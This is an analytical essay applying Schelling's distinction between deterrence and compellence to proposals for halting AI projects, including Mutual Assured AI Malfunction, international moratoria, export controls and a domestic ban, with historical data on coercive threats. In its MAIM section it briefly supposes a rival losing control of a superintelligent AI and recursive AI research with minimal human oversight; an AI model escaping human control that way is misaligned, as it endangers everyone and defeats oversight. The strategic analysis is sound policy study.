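# Deterrence, compellence and threats to halt AI projects

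## What Schelling meant by deterrence and compellence

Deterrence and compellence are the two forms of coercion, which means influencing someone's choice by threatening harm or inflicting a limited amount of it. A deterrent threat is meant to keep someone from starting an action, as in "cross this border and we will fight." A compellent threat is meant to make someone act, turn back or stop what they are doing, and it may include pressure that has already begun, as in "the bombing will go on until you withdraw." The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he argued that compellence is usually harder to achieve than deterrence. His distinction now matters for proposals about artificial intelligence, because how hard it is to make their threats work depends partly on whether they are meant to deter or compel. Under Mutual Assured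 AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other proposals would have governments demand a halt to frontier AI development.

Schelling (1921–2016) served with the Marshall Plan in Europe and then in the White House. According to the Nobel Prize organization's page *Thomas C. Schelling*, he shared the 2005 economics prize for using game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to study conflict and cooperation. Governments already used the practices he described. In Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), Joshua Pollack recalls a 1956 interview in which John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, credited "the policy of deterrence" with success in three crises with China. Pollack points out that in two of them Washington had been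 trying to make China stop fighting, which is compellence. Officials still tend to use "deterrence" for both.

### Brute force and coercion

Before dividing coercion into deterrence and compellence, Schelling distinguished it from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's first chapter. Brute force means taking or disabling something directly, whatever its owner chooses to do. An army can seize a province if it is stronger than the army defending it, but a government that wants its enemy to hand the province over has to know what the enemy values and fears, because the enemy will make the decision. Unlike brute force, which succeeds by being used, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve.

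The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. In Schelling's example, hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. The classification can also depend on whether one considers individuals or their government. German bombs in 1940 might terrify Londoners into fleeing, but for Churchill's government they reduced efficiency by making people late for work.

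Brute force cannot obtain cooperation, but a threat can if it meets two conditions. Complying must be less bad for the target than the threatened harm, and the target must believe that it will avoid the harm by complying. The promise to withhold the harm, stated or implied, is the assurance. Without it, the target has no reason to comply, because it can expect the harm either way.

Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, a guide for military practitioners, also divides both deterrence and compellence by method into punishment, which threatens pain, and denial, which threatens to make the unwanted action fail. Her Gulf War example shows how one campaign can combine deterrence, compellence and force. American troops went to the region in 1990 to deter an Iraqi move into Saudi Arabia, air strikes on Iraq in January 1991 served largely to compel a withdrawal from Kuwait, and a ground invasion was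 prepared to drive the Iraqi army out by force.

### Who has to make the next move

Schelling (1966, ch. 2, "The Art of Commitment") says that deterrence and compellence differ in timing and initiative. In his example, one driver parks across another's path. The parked driver's threat is passive, since the cars will crash only if the other driver decides to hit him. If the second driver threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves, he still has to decide whether to collide, so the parked driver keeps the advantage. To gain the advantage, the second driver must drive so fast that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Even that may fail, because starting a car can take longer than stopping one, and the parked driver may not get away in time.

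A deterrer prepares his threat and waits, as when he lays a minefield and hopes that nobody walks into it. A compeller has to act, or commit himself irrevocably to acting, and often he has to begin before the target will believe him. Compellent punishment therefore often continues *until* the target acts, whereas deterrent punishment follows only *if* the target acts.

Whoever applies continuing pressure must be able to bear it for as long as the target holds out. Someone who sets a trip-wire can threaten damage far out of proportion to what it protects, because the damage never happens if the threat works. A compeller who is already inflicting the damage can't go that far. Schelling illustrated this with a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain puts a knife to the throat of the only man who can say where the money is. The captain's mate laughs, because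 a dead man cannot tell them.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) had already explained how the difference between deterrence and compellence affects the size of a threat. An excessive threat is merely superfluous in deterrence, but it can defeat its own purpose in compellence, because it starts to take effect as soon as the threatener sets it going. He proposed threatening a risk instead of a certainty. Nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, but if he starts rocking the boat, the companion may take notice. Schelling compared a 1 percent risk of enormous disaster for each week of defiance to steady weekly damage worth 1 percent of that disaster. Both sides bear the risk and it accumulates (ten weeks at that rate come to nearly 10 percent), so the method suits only demands that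 the target can meet quickly.

### Why compellence is harder

Most of the difficulties that *The Art of Commitment* describes grow out of this need to start something and bring it to an end.

A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the target can put off compliance forever. The deadline must also leave enough time to comply. A deterrent threat such as "If you cross the line, we shoot" can stand for decades without a date, because the other side decides when, if ever, to cross. The timing of the pressure has to fit the demand as well. Schelling noted that it makes little sense to mount a six-week bombing campaign and promise to stop it once insurgents have stayed quiet for six months.

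It can also be unclear how much the threatener wants. "Stop where you are" is simple, but "go back" leaves open how far. The location of a deterrent position often makes its purpose clear, as it was clear what the Western garrison in West Berlin stood ready to resist. Had NATO sent a force to relieve Budapest during the Soviet intervention of 1956, the Soviets would have had to guess how far it meant to go, perhaps only to the city or perhaps through all of Hungary. Demands for results are even vaguer than demands for particular actions. When the United States bombed North Vietnam to weaken the Vietcong, the insurgents in the South, Schelling suspected that Washington did not know exactly which kinds of Northern help mattered most, and Hanoi may not have known either.

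A compeller's assurances are harder to prove in advance than a deterrer's. The deterrent threat "one more step and I shoot" implies "and if you stop, I won't," and every day without a shot confirms it. A compeller who says "move back a mile" must also persuade the target that he will not then demand a second mile, and he has little evidence to offer except a record of keeping his word. If compliance means lasting good behavior, the target may go back to its old behavior once the pressure is lifted, so the compeller also needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to start the pressure again.

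Later scholarship has emphasized this point more than Schelling did. Brown University's *The Art of Coercion* summarizes a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly, who argues that strong states so often fail to get their way because targets expect punishment even if they comply. Pauly calls the coercer's problem an "assurance dilemma." According to Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, the coercer has to send two conflicting signals, that the threat is real and that it depends on what the target does. Building up the means to hurt the target makes the threat more believable but can make it seem less dependent on the target's behavior.

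A government that withdraws after an ultimatum also visibly submits, whereas one that is deterred from attacking need not admit it. China, for example, could go on saying that it would take Quemoy, an island held by the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan, when it chose. Schelling imagined the United States leaving its base at Guantanamo, in Cuba, after Fidel Castro cut off the water. That would have been a humiliation, whereas leaving because an earthquake had dried up the supply would not. Pressure can thus make yielding more painful as well as making it harder to resist, and if the first effect is larger, the threat is counterproductive. Schelling therefore saw a case for vague or private demands, which are less embarrassing to meet. But vague demands raise the earlier problem that a target cannot easily satisfy a demand it does not understand.

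The threat is also often less clearly connected to the demand in compellence than in deterrence. Troops in Berlin defend Berlin. But suppose the Soviet Union wanted an American airline to stop flying there. Schelling argued that harassing its planes in the Berlin corridor would make plain what would end the harassment, while harassing them over the Pacific, even with the reason announced, would leave the airline wondering what the next demand would be. His ideal compellent action would do little harm if the target complied and great harm if it did not. The initiator could not call it back, and it would stop automatically when the target complied. Schelling could find hardly any international event that fit. Usually the initiator can back out, and the target, knowing this, waits for that to happen.

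Changing a person's mind may be enough to coerce him, but coercing a government may require shifting power inside it, because the people most sensitive to the threat may hold no authority and those in charge may have everything to lose by yielding. Japan's surrender in 1945 owed as much to changes in who held influence as to changes of opinion. Schelling judged that some of Hitler's generals could be coerced even though Hitler himself could not, but the generals' plot against him failed.

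### Threats to stop something already under way

"Don't start" and "go back" are easy to classify, but "stop what you are doing" is harder. Schelling wrote in "The Art of Commitment," on page 77 of *Arms and Influence*, that a threat to deter the continuance of something the opponent is already doing has "some of the character of a compellent threat." His examples include overflights, blockades, occupations and subversion. In such cases the threatener wants a change of behavior, so the deadline matters again, and the threatener may have to begin the pressure instead of holding it ready.

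The word "some" matters because a demand to stop may carry every compellent difficulty or only a few of them, depending on what the target is doing and how well outsiders can see it. If the activity is discrete and well defined, such as flights by U-2 spy planes or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, the obvious demand is "none at all." For subversion or support to insurgents, even "none at all" is ambiguous, because such activity is complex and hard to observe or to trace to its source.

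Six years earlier, Schelling had classed a threat to make an adversary "cease doing something" as compellent, without qualification. Mueller (2022) observes that coercion meant to halt an invasion can count as compelling the enemy to stop or as deterring it from advancing further, and he prefers to treat the two categories as ends of a continuum. The page 77 remark is more useful than either view because it lists the features that make a demand to stop difficult, and one can look for them in a given case before choosing a label.

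### The Cuban missile crisis

Schelling's fullest example begins with a deterrent threat that failed. In 1962 the United States warned the Soviet Union against installing offensive weapons in Cuba. *The Art of Commitment* suggests that some part of the warning was unclear or lacked credibility, and the Soviet Union sent missiles anyway. The missiles would then stay in place unless President Kennedy acted. He needed an action that would threaten damage if Moscow refused to comply, but very little if it complied quickly.

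Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine. It could not remove any missiles. Once the navy's ships were in place, however, they could wait, and Soviet leaders had about forty-eight hours to decide whether their freighters should seek a collision. They could still turn the freighters around by radio. This gave a compellent threat some of the advantages of a deterrent one. It also helped that Washington knew what it wanted, Moscow was able to do it, and outsiders could more or less check the result.

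Blockade suits compellence because it hurts slowly, so no single moment provokes a violent reply. Schelling likened it to a landlord who turns off the water and electricity instead of throwing the tenant out. In June 1945, when French troops refused to leave a part of northern Italy that they had occupied against Allied plans, President Truman cut off the American supplies they depended on, and they withdrew.

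Schelling knew that the Soviet Union had turned its freighters around and removed the missiles, but he did not know the full terms of the settlement. He mentioned a widespread suspicion that the later removal of American missiles from Turkey had been part of a bargain, and the suspicion was correct. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, has reprinted the Soviet ambassador's cable about his meeting with Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, on October 27, 1962. Kennedy warned that the United States might bomb the missile bases. He also offered to end the quarantine, give assurances against an invasion of Cuba and remove the missiles from Turkey within four to five months, provided that Moscow kept the Turkish part secret. He asked for an answer within a day but called this "a request, and not an ultimatum."

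The swap stayed secret for almost three decades. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) recounts that a Pentagon study written without knowledge of it credited the outcome to the threat of serious military action. Two days after the crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a Czechoslovak ally that he had won, since he had extracted an American promise not to attack Cuba. The cable weakens any account in which the blockade and the threat of bombing alone resolved the crisis. But it still fits Schelling's analysis fairly well, because the threat came with a short deadline, a specific demand, explicit assurances and terms that Khrushchev could present as something other than surrender.

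### How far the distinction goes

Schelling warned against drawing too sharp a contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence. Sometimes a defender cannot make a threat believable beforehand and has to do so after the forbidden act has begun, by resisting in a way that shows how much the other side would lose in order to succeed. That can still work if the act takes time, but not if it is completed at once. Once an engagement starts, the difference between deterring and compelling may disappear. In the Korean War, American forces were often on the defensive in the North and on the offensive in the South, so labels based on the prewar boundary were a poor description of what either army was doing. The defender may keep one advantage, since the original boundary makes his demand clear.

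Schelling argued that compellence is harder than deterrence because of how the two kinds of threat are structured. He illustrated the argument with examples he chose himself and did not compare success rates. The belief has since become common among scholars, and Sechser, in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, traces it partly to Schelling's book. Counts of how compellent threats have fared came later. Comparing the two would be difficult even with good data. Biddle explains that successful deterrence is hard to identify, because nobody can be sure why an attack did not happen and the enemy may never have planned one, whereas the success or failure of compellence is visible.

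## Deciding whether a threat against an AI project deters or compels

Proposals to stop AI projects usually contain several demands, some of which can deter while others compel, so it is easier to classify each demand separately. Four questions, which follow from Schelling's remarks on timing and initiative, are enough to classify most demands.

1. **What exactly must the target do, or refrain from doing?** "Don't build superintelligence" has to become something that a government could order and an outsider could check. Without a demand there is no coercion.
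2. **Is the activity already under way?** If it isn't, a demand to refrain is deterrent. If it is, the demand is to stop, and at least some of the compellent difficulties apply.
3. **Who must move next?** A deterrer can wait. A compeller has to set a deadline or begin the pressure.
4. **Does the harm depend on the target's choice?** If the harm will come either way, the act is brute force, even if a warning precedes it.

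The answers can conflict. For example, a government might demand that a rival leave a half-built datacenter unfinished. Construction is already under way, but the research that causes concern has not started. In such cases, noting which difficulties apply is more useful than insisting on classifying the threat as deterrence or compellence.

### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their premise is that no major state could tolerate a rival that alone had superintelligence. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear weapons, and a rival that lost control of it would put everyone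 in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

The threatened responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacenters, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Most of these are denial, since sabotage makes the project fail, but the last is punishment. Hendrycks and his coauthors deny advocating attacks, and they present MAIM largely as a description of how states would behave anyway.

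Their red line is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development rather than today's AI-assisted kind. They chose it because AI systems that design their successors at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into an unassailable one. Minimal human oversight would also increase the risk of losing control.

### MAIM's demands, one at a time

"Do not start an intelligence recursion" is a deterrent demand as long as nobody has started one. The threatening state can wait, and it carries out sabotage only if the rival goes ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this a "Threat of Sabotage" regime and suggests that the threat alone may lead states to police their own developers. For the regime to be stable, each side would have to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against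 racing to AGI* that because the deterrence is mutual, it should also slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project unless the rival stops it is compellence, because the project is already under way and the rival will continue unless the threatener acts. The threatener has to say how much of the project must end and by when, and it may have to begin the sabotage before the rival believes the threat.

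"Accept inspection" also compels, though it sounds milder, because the rival must admit inspectors and keep admitting them. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on espionage alone. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, found this reasoning circular in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state threatens to sabotage any rival that crosses a line, but it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it without the inspections that the threat is supposed to obtain. A state could avoid this circularity by threatening assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which Abecassis likened to blackmail. That would be compellence by punishment, and it would weaken the connection between threat and demand that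 Schelling considered important.

"Do not harden your datacenters" is in practice a compellent demand, though it is worded as a deterrent one. AI companies already have reason to protect their work against ordinary thieves, so complying would mean halting or reversing security work and staying exposed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, instead recommends that the United States commit itself to responses such as sanctions if another state steals its AI models or attacks its AI infrastructure. A government that took this advice would be threatening to punish the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

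Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make a narrower demand about hardening, asking states to avoid only what rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They also see some benefit in hardening that happens anyway, since it takes resources from research and helps reveal a rival's intentions. The demand matters because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, MAIM would rest on the threat of ballistic attacks alone if AI projects came to resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and that would be dangerously unstable.

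A state might also use brute force, disabling a project regardless of what its owner decides. The state then needs no demand and offers no assurance, because compliance would change nothing. From outside, this can look just like the start of a compellent campaign, but an attacker trying to compel would stop if the owner gave in.

### Sabotage without attribution

Some critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, objected that MAIM lacks nuclear deterrence's reliable retaliation and reliable way to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that this was the wrong standard because MAIM is preemption. States would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, rather than wait to retaliate after an attack. They also argued that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage. A RAND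 researcher and his colleagues had described the threat as "unilateral and coercive," but Hendrycks and Khoja called it self-defense.

A state can justify a threat as self-defense whether the threat is meant to deter or compel. Kennedy could have called his blockade defensive, but it was still meant to compel. A preemptive strike is brute force if the state would carry it out whatever the project's owner promised. But a policy of making such strikes can also deter other states that expect them and are still deciding whether to go ahead with a project.

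Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence by denial doesn't need retaliation, although the original paper's conclusion does promise "a retaliatory response." Attribution is harder to dismiss. Suppose a project is worth V to its owner if it crosses the red line and succeeds, and a smaller amount, v, if it stays below the line and succeeds. Let p be the chance that sabotage ruins it above the line, and q the chance below. Ignoring costs, the owner does better to stay below only if

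(1 − q)v > (1 − p)V.

If sabotage is equally likely in both cases, then p = q and the condition reduces to v > V, which is false by assumption. Indiscriminate sabotage therefore doesn't change the owner's choice, short of certain ruin. With V = 10 and v = 4, a 50 percent chance of ruin either way gives expected values of 5 for crossing the line and 2 for staying below it, so the owner crosses. If the chance of ruin is 70 percent above the line and 10 percent below it, the expected values are 3 and 3.6, so the owner stays below.

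The owner need not know who the saboteur is, but it must believe that staying below the line makes it safer. Unexplained failures are unlikely to convince it of that, because it may blame bad luck or conclude that somebody intends to wreck whatever it builds. A government could announce the line publicly while never admitting to a particular act, and Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing talks to clarify how states would respond to specific developments. In the worst case, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." That works only if the target can tell which line it crossed, which it can't learn from an anonymous malfunction alone.

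Anonymity is a bigger problem for compellence than for deterrence. An owner under pressure to stop has to know what would end the sabotage and who could promise to end it. A private channel might solve this, since the saboteur could state its terms to the rival government while denying everything in public. The secrecy would also make yielding less humiliating. Without such a channel, the owner may simply tolerate the sabotage and continue the project. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept developing AI at a reduced pace. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development, though he called this a limited sample.

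### How "don't start" turns into "stop"

A threat can change from deterrent to compellent even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a government warns a rival in January not to begin an intelligence recursion, when human researchers still direct the rival's work. By September, AI systems choose most of the experiments and people approve them. The rival may now have to shut something down to obey the same warning, and the government can no longer simply wait and has to decide whether to act.

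Abecassis expects this to happen through salami tactics, in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. He argues that the help AI gives to AI researchers grows smoothly, and that developers can get closer to recursion without aiming for it. A company that tries to build the best programming model will probably also get a model that is better at AI research.

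Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But a grid collapse would be sudden, and everyone would notice it. Ambiguity is less useful when the forbidden activity develops gradually, because the target can always suppose that the line is a little further on.

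Precise red lines also have a drawback. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines are an effective proposal, and even supporters saw problems. One researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For instance, a threshold score on a benchmark is easy to check, but a company could cross it without starting a recursion, or start one without crossing it.

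Figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, give some idea of how near the line is. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters (2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early in the year. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time, more than the "fleet of thousands" in Hendrycks's example of a recursion. But his example also required fully automated research, and Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. By MAIM's definition, Anthropic had therefore not crossed the line in August. A rival government might doubt that it should wait for full autonomy, since much of the acceleration it fears could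 come before that.

That verdict also depends on what the company chose to disclose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so measuring it takes direct evidence from inside the companies. A foreign government can get that evidence by reading what the companies publish, spying on them, or demanding inspection. Unless its spies are very good, it may have to compel inspection before its threat can deter recursion.

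The timing problem is worse for more serious threats, such as war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to prevent a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity." They think either might risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. If so, the most serious threats become credible at about the time when deterrence has failed and the threat must compel the rival to stop.

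### Demands for a halt

Proposals for an international halt also mix deterrence and compellence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for MIRI. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The coalition would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. Once a member has stopped, a threat to punish it for restarting is deterrent, because inactivity is the status quo and the member would have to act first.

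Reaching that position, however, can involve compellence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10^24 operations to train when Scher and colleagues wrote, so developers would have to give up a kind of work they were then doing. A government that agrees to this freely is under no threat, but one that joins because of sanctions, which the draft allows for, has been compelled.

States that stay outside an international moratorium are the hardest case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, called in *TIME* in 2023 for a moratorium whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country outside it. The later MIRI draft lists sanctions, visa bans and, more vaguely, "Disrupt ASI development if needed." Announcing such a policy in advance deters outsiders who haven't started a project. If a project is already running, the demand to shut it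 down is compellent, and carrying out the airstrike would be brute force.

In their simplest form, chip export controls involve no demand, though they are often described as pressure. The exporting government withholds the chips whatever the other state does with its AI program, so this is closer to brute force than to a threat. The controls become compellent if the government offers to lift them in return for a halt, much as Truman used American supplies to compel the French in 1945. A threat to impose new controls if a rival starts a particular project would be deterrent.

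Appeals carry no threat. Al Jazeera reported in November 2026 that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He set a deadline, as a compeller would, but attached no penalty for missing it, and he asked for oversight rather than a halt. Anthropic's appeal does concern halts. The Decoder reported that the company wants governments and developers to be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier work so that alignment research and social institutions can keep up.

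A domestic ban threatens the country's own companies. The bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as the magazine *Reason* described it that November. If Congress passed it, the bill would deter companies from starting the prohibited work and compel those already doing it to stop. A government can arrange deadlines and assurances much more easily at home, where it has courts and inspectors. The bill would not threaten foreign developers, however, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

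### Whether governments have made such threats

In April 2025 Abecassis asked why nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. It is not clear that any government has openly threatened another's AI project since then, though governments may have made threats in private. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, mentions that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. As Gunitsky briefly describes it, the statement is a warning with no demand or stated consequence, though it could later be used to justify a threat. In July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still treated the lack of a declared American AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap, and the strategy it recommends would protect American AI, not stop anyone else's.

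The verdicts below hold only while the answers in the second column do.

| Demand or measure | Already under way? | Who must act next? | Does the harm depend on the target's choice? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not start an intelligence recursion" | No | Target | Yes | Deterrence, becoming compellence as research is automated |
| "Stop this project" | Yes | Threatener | Yes | Compellence |
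| "Accept inspection" | No, the target must begin something new | Threatener | Yes | Compellence |
| "Do not harden your datacenters" | Usually | Threatener | Yes | Usually compellence |
| Disabling a project whatever its owner decides | Yes | Attacker | No | Brute force |
| "Do not restart," to a treaty member that has stopped | No | Target | Yes | Deterrence |
| "Join the treaty and stop," backed by sanctions | Yes | Coalition | Yes | Compellence |
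| "Shut down," to a non-member with a running project | Yes | Coalition | Yes | Compellence; an airstrike itself is brute force |
| Chip export controls with no demand attached | Either | Exporter | No | Not a threat; closest to brute force |
| Export controls that end if the target halts | Yes | Exporter | Yes | Compellence |
| Appeals for oversight or a pause | Yes | Target | No harm threatened | Not coercion |
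| Domestic ban | At some companies | Companies that haven't started; the government for the rest | Yes | Deters new work and compels existing work to stop; no threat to foreign states |

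## Checking the record of threats to stop something already under way

Governments have hardly ever openly threatened one another's AI projects, so evidence on whether such threats work has to come from older disputes over territory, policy and weapons. Political scientists' counts of how many of those threats worked give some support to Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but less than they first appear to.

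### How often threats have worked

The main source on compellence is Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), a dataset of 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. Sechser left out threats made during wars, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and demands to accept a seizure the threatening state had already made. He kept bluffs, and demands made in the hope of a refusal, because their insincerity may be obvious only in hindsight.

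Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* (2017) used the same episodes to ask whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others, and applied a stricter test of success. For deterrence, the usual starting point is Huth and Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984). They collected cases in which one state seemed ready to attack another and a third state threatened to defend the intended victim.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
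|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 compellent threats, 1918–2001 | The target met all the demands, even if the threatener used some force first | 41% |
| *Standoffs* | The same threats, counted as 242 pairs of states | The target met all the demands and the threatener used no force | About 30% |
| Huth and Russett | 54 deterrent threats, 1900–1980 | The would-be attacker held back | 57% |

Being stronger did not seem to help. In Sechser's data, threats succeeded 36 percent of the time when the threatener outspent its target on armed forces, and 60 percent of the time otherwise. Nuclear-armed states did worse than others (20 percent against 32 percent in *Standoffs*), although the difference was no longer statistically significant once Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for the stakes, the conventional military balance and other factors. They argue that nuclear weapons are no use for seizing a disputed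 city or rescuing hostages, and that a compeller's stakes are rarely high enough to justify using them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, are more open to the idea that nuclear threats can work. They also find a success rate of only 30 percent, but think the successes generally occurred where their theory predicts.

Half of the threats accompanied by a mobilization or another show of force succeeded, compared with one in eight of the rest. Schelling put a lot of weight on deadlines, so it is surprising that Sechser found few compellent threats with an explicit deadline, though some had an implied one. Sechser left open whether deadlines make success more likely.

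None of these counts separates out demands to *stop* something. Sechser sorted demands by subject, such as territory or policy. *Standoffs* lists many failed demands to stop something, including Israel's demand in 1978 that Syria stop shelling Beirut and South Africa's demands in the 1980s that its neighbors stop supporting African National Congress rebels, but a success rate can't be calculated from a list of failures.

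### Why the rates cannot simply be compared

Datasets of crises omit the most successful deterrent threats, because those threats prevent a crisis from starting. Suppose a hundred governments would attack a neighbor if nobody threatened to defend it, and a standing threat dissuades ninety of them. The other ten start a crisis, and five of those back down after a further warning. A researcher who counts only crises will report a success rate of 50 percent, although threats prevented 95 of the 100 attacks.

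Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, used this kind of reasoning to explain a dispute over Huth and Russett's work. In a later version of their data, Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the cases and accepted only ten as real deterrence encounters, with at most two successes. They excluded many cases because they doubted that the attacker or the defender was serious. Fearon argued that this left mostly determined attackers, which would lower the success rate even if deterrence generally works. A government that doubts the defender's resolve may start a crisis and back down when it learns the defender is serious. But a government that expects resistance and starts a crisis anyway must want its goal badly, so even a highly credible warning will probably fail.

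The record of compellent threats is also selective. A government usually threatens after a request has failed, and a target that would have given in easily may already have done so, so the recorded threats are likely to involve stubborn targets. There could also be an opposite bias, since governments may avoid making threats they expect to fail. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear-armed states did badly because they chose harder disputes. They found the reverse, since 51 percent of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. This finding helps with the nuclear question but can't correct the comparison between compellence and deterrence.

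The success rate also depends on how success is defined, as the drop from 41 to 30 percent within one set of cases shows. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* presents another dataset, covering 1895 to 1985, that treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure. Under a rule that requires full compliance, by contrast, a target that gives up most of what was demanded counts the same as one that gives up nothing.

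Sechser compared his 41 percent success rate for compellent threats with estimates of 59 and 50 percent for deterrence, and called the conclusion that compellence is harder "only tentative." His caution seems right. An earlier study by Walter Petersen also found deterrence more successful, but it counted every war between states as a failed compellent threat, including surprise attacks made without any prior demand.

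### Why a target might resist

One explanation for the gap comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on individual choices. Participants generally felt a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. To avoid a certain loss, they also took risks that they would not take to win something. Deterrence requires a government to forgo a gain, whereas compellence requires it to accept a loss. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, it takes twice as much harm to make a government hand over a province as to keep it from taking one of equal value.

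The theory may not apply to cabinets as it does to individuals, and it depends on what the target already considers its own. Lebow and Stein pointed out that Washington saw its threats in the 1950s to defend Taiwan as deterrence, while Beijing saw them as an attempt to make China accept the loss of part of its territory.

Another explanation, which Sechser credits to Barry Posen, is that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands. The assurances that Pauly emphasizes are meant to address this problem.

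### The assurance dilemma

Brown University's summary of Pauly's book puts the success rate of strong states' threats at about a third. Most scholars have looked for the cause of the failures in threats that were too weak or too hard to believe, according to *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), the Watson Institute's summary of an earlier article by Pauly.

The logic of his assurance dilemma is easy to write down. Let H be the threatened harm and C the cost of complying. Let r be the chance of suffering the harm after refusing, and s the chance of suffering it after complying. The target does better to comply only if

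(r − s)H > C.

Only the gap between r and s matters. With H = 100, C = 30, r = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the left side is 40 and the target complies. If the coercer then moves more forces into place, the target becomes more certain that refusal will bring an attack, and r rises to 0.8. But the target also suspects that the attack is coming anyway, so s rises to 0.6. The left side falls to 20 and the target refuses, although the threat is more credible. Pauly describes this dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the book's conclusion.

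Power alone doesn't make a coercer's assurances credible. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that the credibility of an assurance depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. A target has more to fear from a strong state that changes its mind than from a weak one. This may partly explain why the stronger threateners in Sechser's data did worse, though selection could produce the same pattern.

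### Libya

On December 19, 2003, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. It had been under American sanctions since the 1980s and under United Nations sanctions from 1992, after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Nobody publicly gave Libya an ultimatum about its weapons. But its officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. That October, the United States and its allies intercepted a ship bound for Libya with parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs.

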